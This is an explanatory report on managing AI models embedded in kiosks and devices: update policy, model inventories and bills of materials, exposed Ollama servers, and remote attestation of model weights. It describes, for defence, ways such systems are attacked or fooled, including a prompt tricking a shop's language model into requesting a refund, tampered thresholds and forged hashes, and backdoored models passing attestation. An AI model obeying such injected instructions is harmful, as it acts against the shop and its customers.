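A supplier with a permanent connection to a device can use that connection for more than updates. Cooler Screens replaced the glass doors of refrigerators in Walgreens pharmacies with screens that showed advertisements and the products inside. It sued Walgreens in 2023. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in January 2025 that Cooler Screens' founder had cut the data feeds to the doors in more than 100 Chicago-area stores in December 2023, during the dispute. Without the feeds, the screens could not show customers what was in the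 refrigerators.

The case involved a data feed, not a model, and suppliers appear to rarely use a remote connection against a customer so openly. But the same thing could happen with an age check whose licence the maker must renew every month. If the maker and the shop disagree about a bill, the maker could disable the checkouts remotely. A shop can protect itself with a contract that forbids disconnection during a dispute, but winning a court case a year later would not keep the checkouts running in the meantime. The shop is in a stronger position if the model keeps working offline.

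On-device models also have an advantage when a supplier goes out of business. In December 2024 Embodied, the maker of a talking children's robot called Moxie, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working because their conversations depended on a cloud service. Embodied later released software that let technically skilled owners run a replacement server. A robot with its language model on board could have kept talking without a server.

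When support for an on-device model ends, the model keeps running and making the same mistakes, with no visible sign that anything has changed. The checkout still estimates ages, but nobody corrects it when its camera deteriorates or when teenagers find a trick that fools it. The surrounding software also stops receiving security fixes, so an old age estimator can become a way into the shop's network. The law may set a minimum support period, but many machines will outlast it.

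Disconnecting an unsupported kiosk from the network reduces the risk of a remote attack but doesn't correct the model's wrong answers. If the model checks ages, the operator could turn off automatic approval and have an employee check every customer, so that the checkout remains useful. This is possible only if the maker built the model so that the operator can switch it off separately. Buyers can also ask the maker to deposit its software and signing keys with a third party, which would release them if the maker closed, though somebody would still need the skills to use them.

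### Fast fixes or testing first

Central updates are better for most individual owners. A family cannot test a language model, and a corner shop is unlikely to have a collection of faces with known ages. If every owner had to approve every update, many never would, and their devices would run for years with faults the maker had already fixed. Hanff suggests that Chrome should download its model only when someone first uses an AI feature. That would suit a writing aid, but it would leave the scam detector without a model when the first scam page appeared.

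However, owners know things that the maker does not. A hospital knows its patients, and a shop near a university knows that many of its customers are close to the age limit. Whether the shop should test an update before installing it depends on the harm from waiting and the chance that the test will find a fault. If the current model wrongly approves *a* customers a day because of a fault that the update fixes, and the test takes *T* days, waiting causes up to *aT* wrong approvals. If the update has a new fault with probability *q*, the test would find that fault with probability *s*, and the fault would cause *b* extra wrong approvals a day for the *D* days before the maker would otherwise correct it, the test prevents about *qsbD* wrong approvals on average.

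If a fault lets through one underage customer every ten days, delaying the update for a week of testing allows at most 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 wrong approvals. Suppose the update has a 5% chance of a new fault, the test finds 60% of such faults, and a fault would cause one extra wrong approval a day for 30 days. The test then prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 1 × 30 = 0.9 wrong approvals on average, so testing first is slightly better. If teenagers have discovered the old fault and two get through every day, waiting allows 14 wrong approvals, and the shop should install the update at once. These numbers are invented, and a real shop could only estimate *q* and *s*, but the decision usually depends most on whether anyone is already exploiting the old fault.

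Makers could ease this choice by separating security fixes from changes in the model's behaviour. Chrome's certificate list and its language model arrived within the same few minutes. A delay to the list could expose the user to a fraudulent website, while a writing aid could arrive a week late without hurting anybody. The problem is harder for Apple's customers because the model and the security fixes come in one system update. A maker that sent the two separately could install urgent fixes immediately, announce a new model some weeks ahead, and let organisations keep the old one until they had finished testing.

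If an owner can delay an update, the delay needs a deadline, or the maker will end up supporting every version it has released. The owner also has to know that the update is coming. At the University of Waterloo, a notice about a new face-analysis model would have gone to a company that the university had no contract with.

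## How can an organisation find out which models it runs, and where?

An organisation can test or delay a model's update only if it knows it has the model. An asset registry is a maintained record of which devices exist and which models and versions they run. A supermarket chain with a registry could look up in a few minutes which checkouts still had a faulty age estimator. To build the registry, the chain first has to find its models, and its existing records are unlikely to help much.

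### Why ordinary inventories miss models

An ordinary IT inventory lists hardware and programs, so it can miss AI models. A model is often a data file that belongs to a program, inside a machine bought for another purpose. An inventory at the University of Waterloo could have listed all 29 snack machines, with their card readers, and still not mentioned face analysis. Chrome's language model is even easier to overlook, because two computers with the same version of the browser look identical in a software inventory, although only one of them may hold the 4-gigabyte model.

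The US government's inventory of connected devices has the same weakness because it defines devices by their hardware. In December 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, told agencies to list devices containing programmable controllers, sensors, integrated circuits and other parts that collect and transmit data, according to Nextgov/FCW's *‘Relatively few’ agency policies met standards for IoT security, OMB reports* (2024). A smart camera qualifies because of its sensor and chip, so an agency could list every camera correctly without recording which ones recognise faces.

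Spending records have a different gap, because anyone can download an open-weight model for free. The Indian news agency IANS reported in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) that Airbnb and DoorDash had told congressional investigators they paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they used. Updates that add a model to a device leave no invoice either. For example, a shop might buy a camera that only records video, and two years later the maker could add a model that counts customers.

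### The Canadian guidance

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security treats finding and classifying edge AI systems as the foundation of its edge AI guidance, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The guidance advises organisations that develop, deploy or operate edge AI, and its examples include smart point-of-sale kiosks.

The organisation first identifies every edge system that uses any form of AI, including features that are not obvious. The Centre counts rule-based automation as well as trained models. This makes the list longer, but staff can record a supplier's "smart" feature without first establishing whether it contains a neural network. Simple rules can also be dangerous. In the Centre's example, an attacker raises the trigger of a safety alarm from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch.

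For each system, the organisation records its purpose, the likely consequences of a failure, any effect on physical processes, and whether staff could switch to another method or take over by hand. It also records how the system depends on other systems, such as whether it runs entirely locally or relies partly on the cloud. It then assigns the system to one of three risk tiers: safety-critical, business-critical or operational. A hospital might class a model that controls an infusion pump as safety-critical and one that counts visitors as operational.

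These tiers are a poor guide to privacy risk. Waterloo's snack machines would probably have counted as operational, because they could keep selling snacks if the age estimates failed. The Centre deals with privacy separately by asking organisations to map what data each system collects, where it is stored and whether it goes to a vendor. A registry needs that information too, or a machine that photographs everyone will be ranked lowest because it looks harmless.

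The Centre wants a "living inventory" connected to the organisation's procedure for approving changes, so that a new AI capability triggers a review. This works well for changes the organisation makes itself. When the maker changes a model remotely, the procedure starts only if the maker announces the change or the device reports a new version or hash.

The organisation should then extend the inventory to the firmware, operating systems, models, software libraries, datasets and configuration files in each system. The Centre recommends doing this with software bills of materials and, "where possible", model bills of materials that record each model's origin and version.

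An organisation that finds all this daunting can begin with what the Centre calls the "1 device" exercise. It chooses one representative or important device and answers four questions:

- What does the device decide by itself?
- Which inputs influence those decisions?
- What happens if the device fails or somebody compromises it?
- What is the fallback if the AI stops working or nobody can trust it any longer?

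These are good questions to ask about a checkout with an age check. For a Waterloo snack machine, the answers would have been reassuring, because it decided nothing important and students could still buy snacks if the face analysis failed. The question about inputs might have revealed the camera, but only if somebody had thought of an age estimate as a decision.

The guidance does not explain how to carry out the discovery exercise or specify who should keep the record when the maker, operator and site owner are different companies.

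### A record for one checkout

The table shows a registry record for an invented self-checkout. Companies A to E are also invented, and the hashes are shortened. A common type of hash, SHA-256, has 64 characters.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Self-checkout 04-117, with its serial number | Retailer |
| Location | Lane 4, Harbour Street store | Retailer |
| Maker, operator, site owner | A makes it, retailer B operates it, C owns the building | Contracts |
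| Supplier chain | A licenses the age check from D, which adapted a base model from E | A and D |
| Hardware | Processor and camera types; no microphone | A, confirmed by inspection |
| Model | Age estimator, version 13, 8-bit copy | A |
| Weights hash | 7c1e…94b0 | Device |
| Adapter | Camera adapter, version 2, hash a05d…3f17 | Device |
| Settings | Threshold 25, face crop of 224 × 224 pixels, hash e8b2…60cc | Device |
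| Decision made | Approves alcohol sales at an estimate of 25 or above and calls an employee for everyone else | Retailer |
| Data | Keeps estimates and versions for 30 days, keeps no images, sends daily totals to A | A, confirmed by monitoring its traffic |
| Update source | A's server; B may delay an update by 14 days; version 12 remains as a spare | Contract and device |
| Last test | A tested version 13 on this type of checkout on 28 October 2026 | A's test report |
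| Risk tier | Business-critical | Retailer |
| Effect of failure | Sells alcohol to minors or delays adults | Retailer |
| Fallback | An employee checks every customer's age; staff last practised this on 12 October 2026 | Retailer |
| End of support | December 2030 | Contract |
| Responsible person | Head of store systems | Retailer |
| Last confirmed | A technician read the hashes on 2 December 2026 | Retailer |

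The weights, adapter and settings have separate hashes so that the retailer can see which of them has changed. If the checkout uses a second model to detect photographs held up to the camera, that model needs its own entry.

The last column helps when entries are wrong. Some entries come from the device, while others only repeat what a supplier said. Both suppliers and buyers make mistakes. Waterloo, for example, gave Ontario's privacy commissioner the wrong name for its software supplier. A retailer checking an old record should start with the entries that nobody has confirmed.

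A retailer with 500 identical checkouts can describe version 13 once and link each checkout to that description, instead of filling in this table 500 times. For each checkout, it then needs to record only the location, the latest hashes and any local exceptions. If E later announces a fault in its base model, the retailer can search the supplier chain for E and list the affected checkouts.

### Bills of materials for models

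Much of this record should come from suppliers, ideally in a form that the retailer's software can read. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines such a bill as a "nested inventory" of the elements that make up software. "Nested" means that each component can have components of its own. For example, a checkout program might contain a face-analysis library, which contains a model. A model bill of materials adds the models, their origins and the data used to train them.

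The two most common formats are CycloneDX, from the OWASP Foundation, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models. An entry can include the model's supplier, its hash, the earlier models it descends from, and a model card, which describes the model's task, structure, training data, test results and limitations. SPDX 3.0 has separate sets of fields for AI models and datasets, and records how they are related. In either format, company D could state that its age estimator descends from E's base model and name the datasets it used.

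Both formats describe a product as the supplier releases it, which is the same for every customer. They are not meant to record that a particular copy is in lane 4, that the shop has changed the threshold, or that the machine broke down last week. A company can add custom entries, but another company's software may not be able to interpret them. Most of the model fields are also optional, so a supplier can produce a valid file that contains very little information about the model.

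Governments have tried to settle what suppliers should include in a software bill of materials for AI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) lists 50 "minimum elements" in seven groups, which cover the bill of materials itself, the overall system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, announced the list on 13 May in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The elements for models include the name, version, producer, hash and lineage. They supplement the minimum elements for ordinary software, which American and other agencies revised in July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

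Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, object that the G7's "minimum elements" are explicitly not mandatory and so cannot serve as a minimum. They also consider some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They warn that without an agreed core, companies may put off the work or spend money collecting information that does little to reduce risk. They propose starting with a smaller set, which seems right for kiosks. A retailer can use a model's hash and lineage when somebody discovers a fault, but it is hard to think of a use for the median and skewness of the training data, which the G7 gives as examples of a dataset's statistical properties.

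The G7's long list, however, has no separate element for the threshold a device applies, its adapter, the number of bits per weight, the update source or the fallback. A supplier could mention some of these under broader headings, but a buyer could not count on it. The working group considered adding a system's level of autonomy but decided against it, partly because countries may deal with it in other ways. If whoever writes the bill has no access to the model file, the G7 advises entering the hash as unknown. This is honest, but it leaves the buyer without the easiest entry to check against the device.

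Even with better forms, a bill of materials could record only what the developer disclosed about the training data because, as Tzoumas points out, nobody can read that data back out of a finished model. Her examples are Microsoft's Florence-2-large and Google's OWLv2, two image models well suited to edge devices, whose publishers have never fully disclosed their training histories. A buyer may get a complete-looking entry that contains little more than a dataset's name.

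### Ways to search

Bills of materials help with products whose suppliers provide them. For everything else, an organisation has to search, and each search method misses different models.

| Method | What it finds best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | Machines the organisation bought | Contractors' machines, free downloads, features that arrive in updates |
| Network scan | Devices that answer on the organisation's network | Offline devices, machines with their own mobile connection, models that accept no outside connections |
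| File search | Models on computers the organisation manages | Locked machines, encrypted models, models built into program code |
| Supplier declarations | Models inside machines the organisation may not open | Anything the supplier does not know about or chooses not to mention |

A network scan finds devices more reliably than it finds models. It may reveal a camera's address and manufacturer, but not what the camera does with its pictures. Models that run as servers are easier to detect because they answer requests. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, normally uses a particular numbered channel, or port. However, in *Ollama Drama*, the internet-scanning company Censys reports that more than a quarter of the Ollama servers it found were on other ports, so a scan of only the usual port would have missed them. By default, Ollama accepts connections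 only from the computer it runs on, so a scan from elsewhere on the network would not find copies that keep this setting.

A file search can look for common model file extensions, such as .gguf, .onnx and .tflite. Chrome's model is in a file called weights.bin, so the search should also look for unusually large files. Neither approach is much use for a microcontroller whose model takes up a few hundred kilobytes of its firmware. Searching for a known hash finds exact copies of a model but misses quantised versions.

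What suppliers declare depends on how the question is worded. A vending company asked whether it "uses AI" can say no in good faith. It is better to ask whether any part of the machine, including parts from other companies, analyses images, sound or text, and whether an update could add such a function. The supplier should have to ask its own suppliers the same questions, since Adaria apparently did not know about the face analysis at Waterloo.

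An inspector who walks around the building can also find cameras that appear in no record, such as one on a mall directory or vending machine. The inspector cannot see whether a model analyses the images, but will know whom to ask.

### Estimating what nobody has found

By comparing two lists, an organisation can estimate how many devices are on neither. Suppose a network scan finds 400 devices with models, purchase records show 300, and 200 devices are on both lists. Together the lists contain

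400 + 300 − 200 = 500

different devices. The scan found 200 of the 300 devices in the purchase records, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the devices, the total N is

N = 400 × 300 / 200 = 600,

so about 100 devices are on neither list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in the next.

The sampling error is fairly small, with a standard formula giving a 95% interval of roughly 565 to 635 devices. But the calculation assumes that a device in the purchase records is no more likely to show up in the scan than any other device, and this is often false.

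Suppose a catering contractor has also installed 300 machines, which it owns and connects through its own mobile network, so they can't appear in the organisation's purchase records or its scan. The scan still lists 400 devices and the purchase records 300, with 200 on both, so the estimate is still 600. The true total is 900, and 400 of those devices are on neither list. The scan found 67% of the devices in the purchase records but only 44% of all devices. The first share is 1.5 times the second, and the estimate is too low by the same factor.

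The estimate can also be too high. If the scan lists a device by its network address and the purchase records use its serial number, staff may not realise that both entries refer to the same machine. If 40 devices went unmatched, the true overlap would be 240 and the total only 500. The estimate would also be too high if each method tended to find devices that the other misses.

An organisation can test whether both lists miss the same devices by inspecting a random sample of sites. Suppose it has 200 sites of similar size and inspects 20 of them. If 100 devices are missing from both lists, the inspectors should find about 10 of them, or about 40 if 400 are missing. The results will be less clear if the contractor's machines are concentrated at a few sites, so the organisation might need to visit more sites or sample offices, shops and warehouses separately.

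### How inventories have fared in the US government

Under a 2020 US law, 23 civilian federal agencies had until 30 September 2024 to list their connected devices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Internet of Things* (2024) that nine would miss the deadline, six of them without giving a new date. Another agency planned no inventory because it said it had no such devices, which is hard to confirm without checking.

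Six of the nine late agencies had finished by May 2026, according to GAO's updates. In April 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services was still considering how to complete its inventory. The Department of Labor blamed its delay on limited resources and more urgent work. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and has many medical devices, expected to finish its first inventory by the end of 2026, more than two years late.

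Agencies' reports can also be inaccurate. Six agencies told OMB that they had granted waivers from the security rules for connected devices. When GAO asked, officials at five of them said they should not have reported any waivers, and OMB had not checked the reports. A waiver is a formal decision and should be easy to report correctly. Agencies would probably make more mistakes with model versions, which change often and which only the supplier may know.

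GAO's evidence shows that large organisations can complete such an inventory, but that doing so may take years even when the law requires one. GAO's updates confirm that six of the late inventories now exist, but do not establish whether they include every device. Listing the models inside the devices would take further work.

### Model servers that anyone can find

Outsiders sometimes discover an organisation's models before its own security staff do. In January 2026, Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published a survey of Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach (The Hacker News, 2026). SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days. Ollama servers are not exposed this way by default, but changing one setting is enough to expose them.

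The 175,000 servers were not necessarily all running at once. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, while about 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and accounted for 76% of all observations. Some of the brief appearances may have been home computers already counted under another internet address. For an organisation worried about misuse, the 23,000 are the better measure of lasting exposure.

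The researchers could not classify the network of 16 to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. SentinelLABS concludes that nearly a fifth of the infrastructure is anonymous. The share of servers with no identifiable owner may be much higher, because tracing a server to a home broadband network identifies the internet provider, not the customer.

Nearly half of the servers advertised that their models could use tools, which means calling other programs. An employee who exposes such a server to test an idea could give strangers a way into the company's files. The servers are mostly ordinary computers and rented cloud machines, so the survey doesn't count models on kiosks. But it shows how easily a model can be missing from an inventory when anyone can install it without buying anything.

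In May 2026, a flaw in Ollama made it urgent for owners to know whether they had the program. The security company Cyera had found the flaw in the code that loads GGUF model files. A remote attacker could use it to read data from a server's memory without logging in, and more than 300,000 exposed servers were potentially at risk, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026). This count and the earlier survey's came from different companies, so comparing them doesn't show that exposure had nearly doubled.

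The flaw was in Ollama itself, not in any particular model, so a registry that listed only models would not have helped. An organisation whose registry also listed the programs on each machine could have searched it for Ollama and updated those machines the same day. SentinelLABS had warned in January that a weakness in one popular model format could affect many of the servers at once, because 48% of them used the same 4-bit format.

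### Models under other names

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committees compare these models to the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, whose network equipment Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They expect models to be harder to trace than equipment, because a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

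Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. IANS reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. A customer who listed every product by name would have recorded Composer 2 without learning that it was built on Moonshot's model. The lineage entry in an AI bill of materials is meant to record the base model, but it works only if the supplier fills it in. The committees recommend an AI bill of materials as one of 12 proposals.

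The committees' warning about the cost of removal has less support. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their prediction that removing these models once they are established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. DoorDash gave much shorter time estimates, expecting to need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system but saying it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. Software is generally easier to replace than radio equipment on thousands of towers.

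DoorDash could give such estimates because it knew which models it was using. It reported approving and deploying 25 Chinese model families, counting only those whose computing and operating costs had reached $5,000. A small model on a kiosk may never cost that much to run, so a registry with a spending threshold would leave it out.

Replacing a model on kiosks would take longer than replacing one on the servers where Airbnb runs its Chinese models, because the maker would have to test the new model on each type of machine. If the operator didn't know which machines had the old model, it would have to find them first. The committees are right that tracing is a problem, but the evidence from DoorDash suggests that a company with good records can usually deal with it in months.

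### What public registers cover

Some governments publish lists of the AI they use. In 2020, Helsinki and Amsterdam opened public registers that describe individual city services, such as a chatbot. British government departments publish records of algorithmic tools that interact directly with people or significantly influence decisions affecting the public.

These registers describe what a system is for, not which devices it runs on or which version each device has. An embedded model can qualify if the authority knows about it and considers its use important enough. Some rules leave out embedded models. The US executive order of December 2020 that created federal inventories of AI uses exempted AI embedded in common commercial products, and gave word processors and map navigation as examples.

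These schemes mostly don't cover private kiosks. The EU is setting up a database that will include some private companies' products, but only those with uses the law treats as high-risk. A shopper who wants to know what a mall directory does with its camera will usually have to ask the mall.

### Cost, and the danger of a good list

The work needed to build a registry depends more on the variety of devices than on their number. Suppose an organisation has 600 devices of 12 types, needs two working days to investigate each type, and takes ten minutes to record each device. That is 24 days plus 100 hours, or about 37 working days. If all 600 devices were different, the investigation alone would take 1,200 days. These figures are invented, but buying fewer kinds of machine would probably save more effort than buying better registry software.

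Keeping the registry up to date can take more work than creating it, particularly if staff have to type in every new version. Devices that report their own versions and hashes avoid most of this work. If some machines can't do this, the organisation could check the safety-critical ones after every update and the rest once a year. A corner shop with two checkouts needs only a page of notes and the phone number of someone who can switch off the age check.

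A complete registry would also be useful to an attacker. It would show which lanes still run a version that a photograph can fool, where the updates come from and whom to impersonate in a call to the help desk. It could save attackers a lot of work, because kiosks are harder to examine remotely than servers exposed to the internet, which attackers can find by scanning.

An organisation has reason to restrict access to its registry, which shows which machines are out of date, but it needs the same information to fix them. It can let a shop manager see only the records for one store, and a supplier only those for its own products. It can also log searches and investigate anyone who downloads the whole list. It can still tell the public what each kind of machine is used to decide, what data it keeps and how to complain, since none of this reveals which machines are out of date.

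The registry also needs protection from tampering. A dishonest technician who can replace a model and edit its expected hash can make the two match, and the next check will not detect the replacement. So the person who installs a model should not be able to approve its hash without a second person.

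## Can a device prove which model it is running?

Even a well-protected registry depends on what the devices report. A technician who replaces a checkout's model might also alter the program that reads its hash, so that it keeps reporting the old hash. Oesch and colleagues therefore give little weight to a hash from an untrusted application. With attestation, a protected part of the device, which the technician cannot change with a service password, records and signs the hashes. A remote computer can then check the report without relying on the rest of the checkout's software.

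### From start-up to signed report

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, divide this work into roles. The IETF published the document in 2023 as RFC 9334. It provides a common vocabulary but no message format, so two devices can both follow it and still produce reports that the other's software cannot read. At a self-checkout, the main roles might fall to these parties:

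| Role in RFC 9334 | At the checkout |
|---|---|
| Attester | The checkout, which produces the signed evidence |
| Endorser | The chip maker, which vouches for the protected hardware and its signing key |
| Reference value provider | The checkout's maker, which lists the hashes of approved versions |
| Verifier | A service that compares the evidence with that list |
| Relying party | The shop's sales system, which decides whether to accept automatic age approvals |

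The process begins when the checkout starts up:

1. Permanent code in the processor hashes the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, and then runs it.
2. The bootloader hashes the operating system and starts it.
3. The operating system hashes the age-check program, weights, adapter and settings before loading them.
4. After each measurement, the protected hardware updates a stored value.
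5. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
6. The protected hardware signs the stored value together with the nonce. The checkout sends the signed result and a list of the component hashes.
7. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recalculates the stored value from the list, and compares each hash with the reference values.

The usual rule for step 4 is

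new value = H(old value ‖ component hash),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Three components with hashes *a*, *b* and *c* give H(H(H(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*) ‖ *c*). Changing any component, or loading them in a different order, changes the final value. Software can add to the chain but cannot set the stored value directly, and nobody knows a practical way to find an addition that would bring it back to the approved value.

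A malicious program cannot keep itself off the list if a trustworthy layer measures it before it starts. No earlier layer exists to measure the first one, so the verifier has to rely on the chip maker's assurance that the first layer's permanent code is sound.

### One checkout passes and another fails

In an invented example, checkout 04-117 is running version 13 of its age estimator. The verifier sends a nonce, and the checkout returns a signed report with a list of hashes, including 7c1e…94b0 for the weights and e8b2…60cc for the settings. The signature is valid, the nonce is the one the verifier sent, and every hash matches the maker's list. The verifier confirms this to the sales system, which accepts the checkout's automatic approvals.

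In the next lane, a technician has lowered the age threshold from 25 to 18 and restarted the machine. The settings file now has a different hash, so the checkout fails verification. Sending yesterday's good report would not help the technician, because it contains an old nonce. Writing the old settings hash into the list would not work either, because the verifier's recalculated value would not match the signed one. The sales system stops accepting automatic approvals from that lane, and an employee checks every customer.

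The failed report shows that the settings file changed, but not why. The check would fail in the same way if head office had approved a new threshold and nobody had updated the reference values. It can also fail because the verifier is unreachable. RFC 9334 allows for this by letting a device get a signed result in advance and show it to other systems later, like a passport. The shop then has to decide how old a result it will accept.

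### Microsoft's design for customers' premises

Attestation can control what a device receives as well as what others accept from it. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, published in September 2026, describes a design in which the device gets model weights, decryption keys, credentials or sensitive data only after an attestation check. It presents the design as a pattern for system designers and does not name a product or report measurements of speed or cost.

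Before releasing anything, the verifier must use attestation to check that the hardware and running software are in an approved state, and provenance to check that the weights and other files are trustworthy. Provenance is the record of where a component came from and how it was built. The design requires both checks because either the machine or the model can be compromised while the other is sound. The build system must also provide evidence, because a signature from the right company is not enough if an intruder controlled the computer that produced the file.

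Release is temporary, and the device keeps access only while it continues to provide fresh evidence that matches the approved state. If somebody changes a component on site, the change shows up as a departure from the approved measurements and is not automatically accepted as the new baseline.

Microsoft also puts ordinary program code, which it calls a mediator, between the model and anything it can act on. The mediator holds the list of permitted actions and releases credentials only for those. If a prompt tricks a language model on a shop's computer into requesting a refund, the mediator can still block the refund. Dangerous or irreversible actions also need independent approval or a physical safeguard, because even a permitted action can do harm.

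A disconnected device cannot receive new policies or notices of revoked keys, so the design requires it to verify and enforce the rules locally. If its hardware cannot protect the assets or provide acceptable evidence, the device should postpone a risky operation or check again before proceeding.

Microsoft leaves open how long the lease should last, which is a tradeoff between security and availability. With a 24-hour lease, a tampered checkout might keep its key for up to a day, while a two-day network failure would disable the age check on an untampered one. A shop can tolerate that if employees check ages instead, but a hospital may not be able to switch off a heart monitor because its lease has expired.

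### What a valid report leaves open

The checkout in the example measured its model at start-up. If an attacker alters the weights in memory an hour later, the stored value stays the same and the next report still passes. The nonce proves only that the signature is recent. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) likewise hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses that hash for every inference. This is reasonable if hardware protects the weights while they are in use, but much weaker if they are in ordinary memory.

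A device can repeat the check while it runs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, describe a system for language models too large for the protected memory on typical devices, which they put at 10 to 32 megabytes. The vendor hides a watermark in the model's layers, and the device periodically copies a few randomly chosen layers into a protected area to look for it. If a model has *M* layers, an attacker has altered *t* of them and each check samples *k*, the chance of escaping *r* checks is

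[C(*M* − *t*, *k*) / C(*M*, *k*)]ʳ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 32 layers, one altered and four sampled, a single check misses the alteration with probability 28/32, or 87.5%. Twenty checks all miss it about 7% of the time. At one check every 50 tokens, the model will have written 1,000 tokens by then. The formula assumes that an altered layer loses its watermark. A watermark that survives quantisation might also survive a small malicious edit, although the system separately looks for changes to the memory that holds the model.

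A report may also cover only part of the machine. Many devices run their models on a separate AI chip, and Oesch and colleagues point out that measuring the main processor reveals nothing about that chip. Even a device running the correct model can give a wrong result if other software changes the picture before the model processes it or changes the answer afterwards.

Even a complete report, like a signature, does not show that the model is good. An inaccurate age estimator passes if its hash is on the list, and so does a model with a hidden backdoor if the maker shipped it as an official release.

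The hashes also can't verify the camera's input. They can confirm that the checkout has the right image-processing program, but not that a living customer is standing in front of it, so a teenager could hold up a photograph without changing any hash.

The reference values need maintenance too. If the maker updates 500 checkouts overnight and the verifier gets the new hashes at noon, all 500 will fail verification in the morning. Each adapter and compiled version needs its own entry. Some protection schemes rearrange a model's weights at every start-up to make them harder to steal, which would defeat a simple hash check. There is also no settled way to report AI components. A draft submitted to the IETF notes that the IETF's standard format for attestation reports has no fields specific to AI, and proposes some for the model's integrity and the origin of its training data.

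The cheapest devices may have no protected hardware. In RFC 9334's example of a Bluetooth speaker, the only real barrier around the signing key might be the sturdy case. According to an earlier survey cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, several stronger protections are too demanding for microcontrollers, but secure boot is feasible. Secure boot makes a device refuse unapproved software when it starts, but does not by itself produce a report that an outsider can check.

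### Whose keys, and whose rules?

One company can fill several of the roles in RFC 9334. If a kiosk's maker supplies the signing key, the reference values and the verifier, the maker is confirming that its own machine runs software it approved. This check can reveal a dishonest technician, but it gives the site owner little protection against the maker.

Some uses of attestation are meant to restrict the device's owner. In one example in RFC 9334, a manufacturer releases a model only to a verified device, so that attackers, "potentially the customer themselves", cannot see its details. Zhang and colleagues aim to prevent anyone from running a model the device vendor has not authorised. Their system resets the device if the check fails. This could stop a reseller from installing an unsafe model, but it could also stop an owner from replacing a bad model with a better one.

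The owner can have a larger role. Birkholz and colleagues describe verifiers that trust only the keys of particular devices, and owners who endorse their own equipment. A retailer could run the verifier and get the reference values from a laboratory that has tested the model. It would still depend on the chip maker, and on the factory having kept the signing keys secret. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies attestation to the software that assesses funding applications, and accepts the same dependence on the hardware vendor.

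The full reports, like a registry, show which machines are out of date, so a shop should share them only with people who need them, such as an inspector.

### Signing a single answer

A stronger kind of evidence links a particular answer to the model that produced it. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) does this on a microcontroller board with 256 kilobytes of working memory. It isolates the program while it reads the sensor and runs the model, and signs the answer only if the program finishes without interruption. The signature covers the program, the model's identity and the answer. The verifier doesn't need to see the input image, which is useful when it shows someone's face.

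The image-recognition model took up 76 kilobytes and needed 1.16 seconds per inference. Isolation added 0.83 milliseconds, which the paper reports as an overhead of 0.07%. Signing the answer took another 230 milliseconds, so a signed answer took about 20% longer than an unsigned one. The researchers leave the signing time out of the overhead because any authenticated answer needs a signature. A checkout could tolerate the delay even with signing included, and the experiment shows that inexpensive hardware with the right security features can do more than secure boot.

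The system assumes that nobody attacks the chip physically and that the model's provider is honest. It also lets the provider limit how many inferences a user may run, to make the model harder to copy, so a consumer group that wanted to test 10,000 faces might need the maker's permission. A valid signature on one answer does not rule out another program on the board using the camera a minute later.

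### Proofs that rely on mathematics

Cryptographic proofs of inference remove the need to trust the device's hardware. The maker publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The device then runs the model and produces a proof that the answer follows from those weights and the stated input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without disclosing the weights.

Many of these systems represent the model's calculation as enormous sums and use a method called sumcheck, which lets the verifier check a sum without adding it up. A small case shows how it works. Let h(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*. The prover claims that the values of h add up to 11 when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. (The four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6.)

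1. The prover adds up the terms over *y* and sends the result, q(*x*) = 5*x* + 3. The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 4, and calculates q(4) = 23. The prover sends r(*y*) = h(4, *y*) = 7*y* + 8, and the verifier checks that r(0) + r(1) = 8 + 15 = 23.
3. The verifier picks a random value for *y*, say 6, and checks that r(6) = 50 agrees with h(4, 6) = 8 + 18 + 24 = 50.

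A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a line other than 5*x* + 3 to pass the first check. Two different lines cross at most once, so they would almost certainly disagree at a random *x* from a huge range, and the error would carry through to the last step. Sumcheck saves the verifier no work with two variables, but with 20 variables the sum has more than a million terms and the verifier needs only 20 rounds. In a proof of inference, the last step uses the commitment to the weights.

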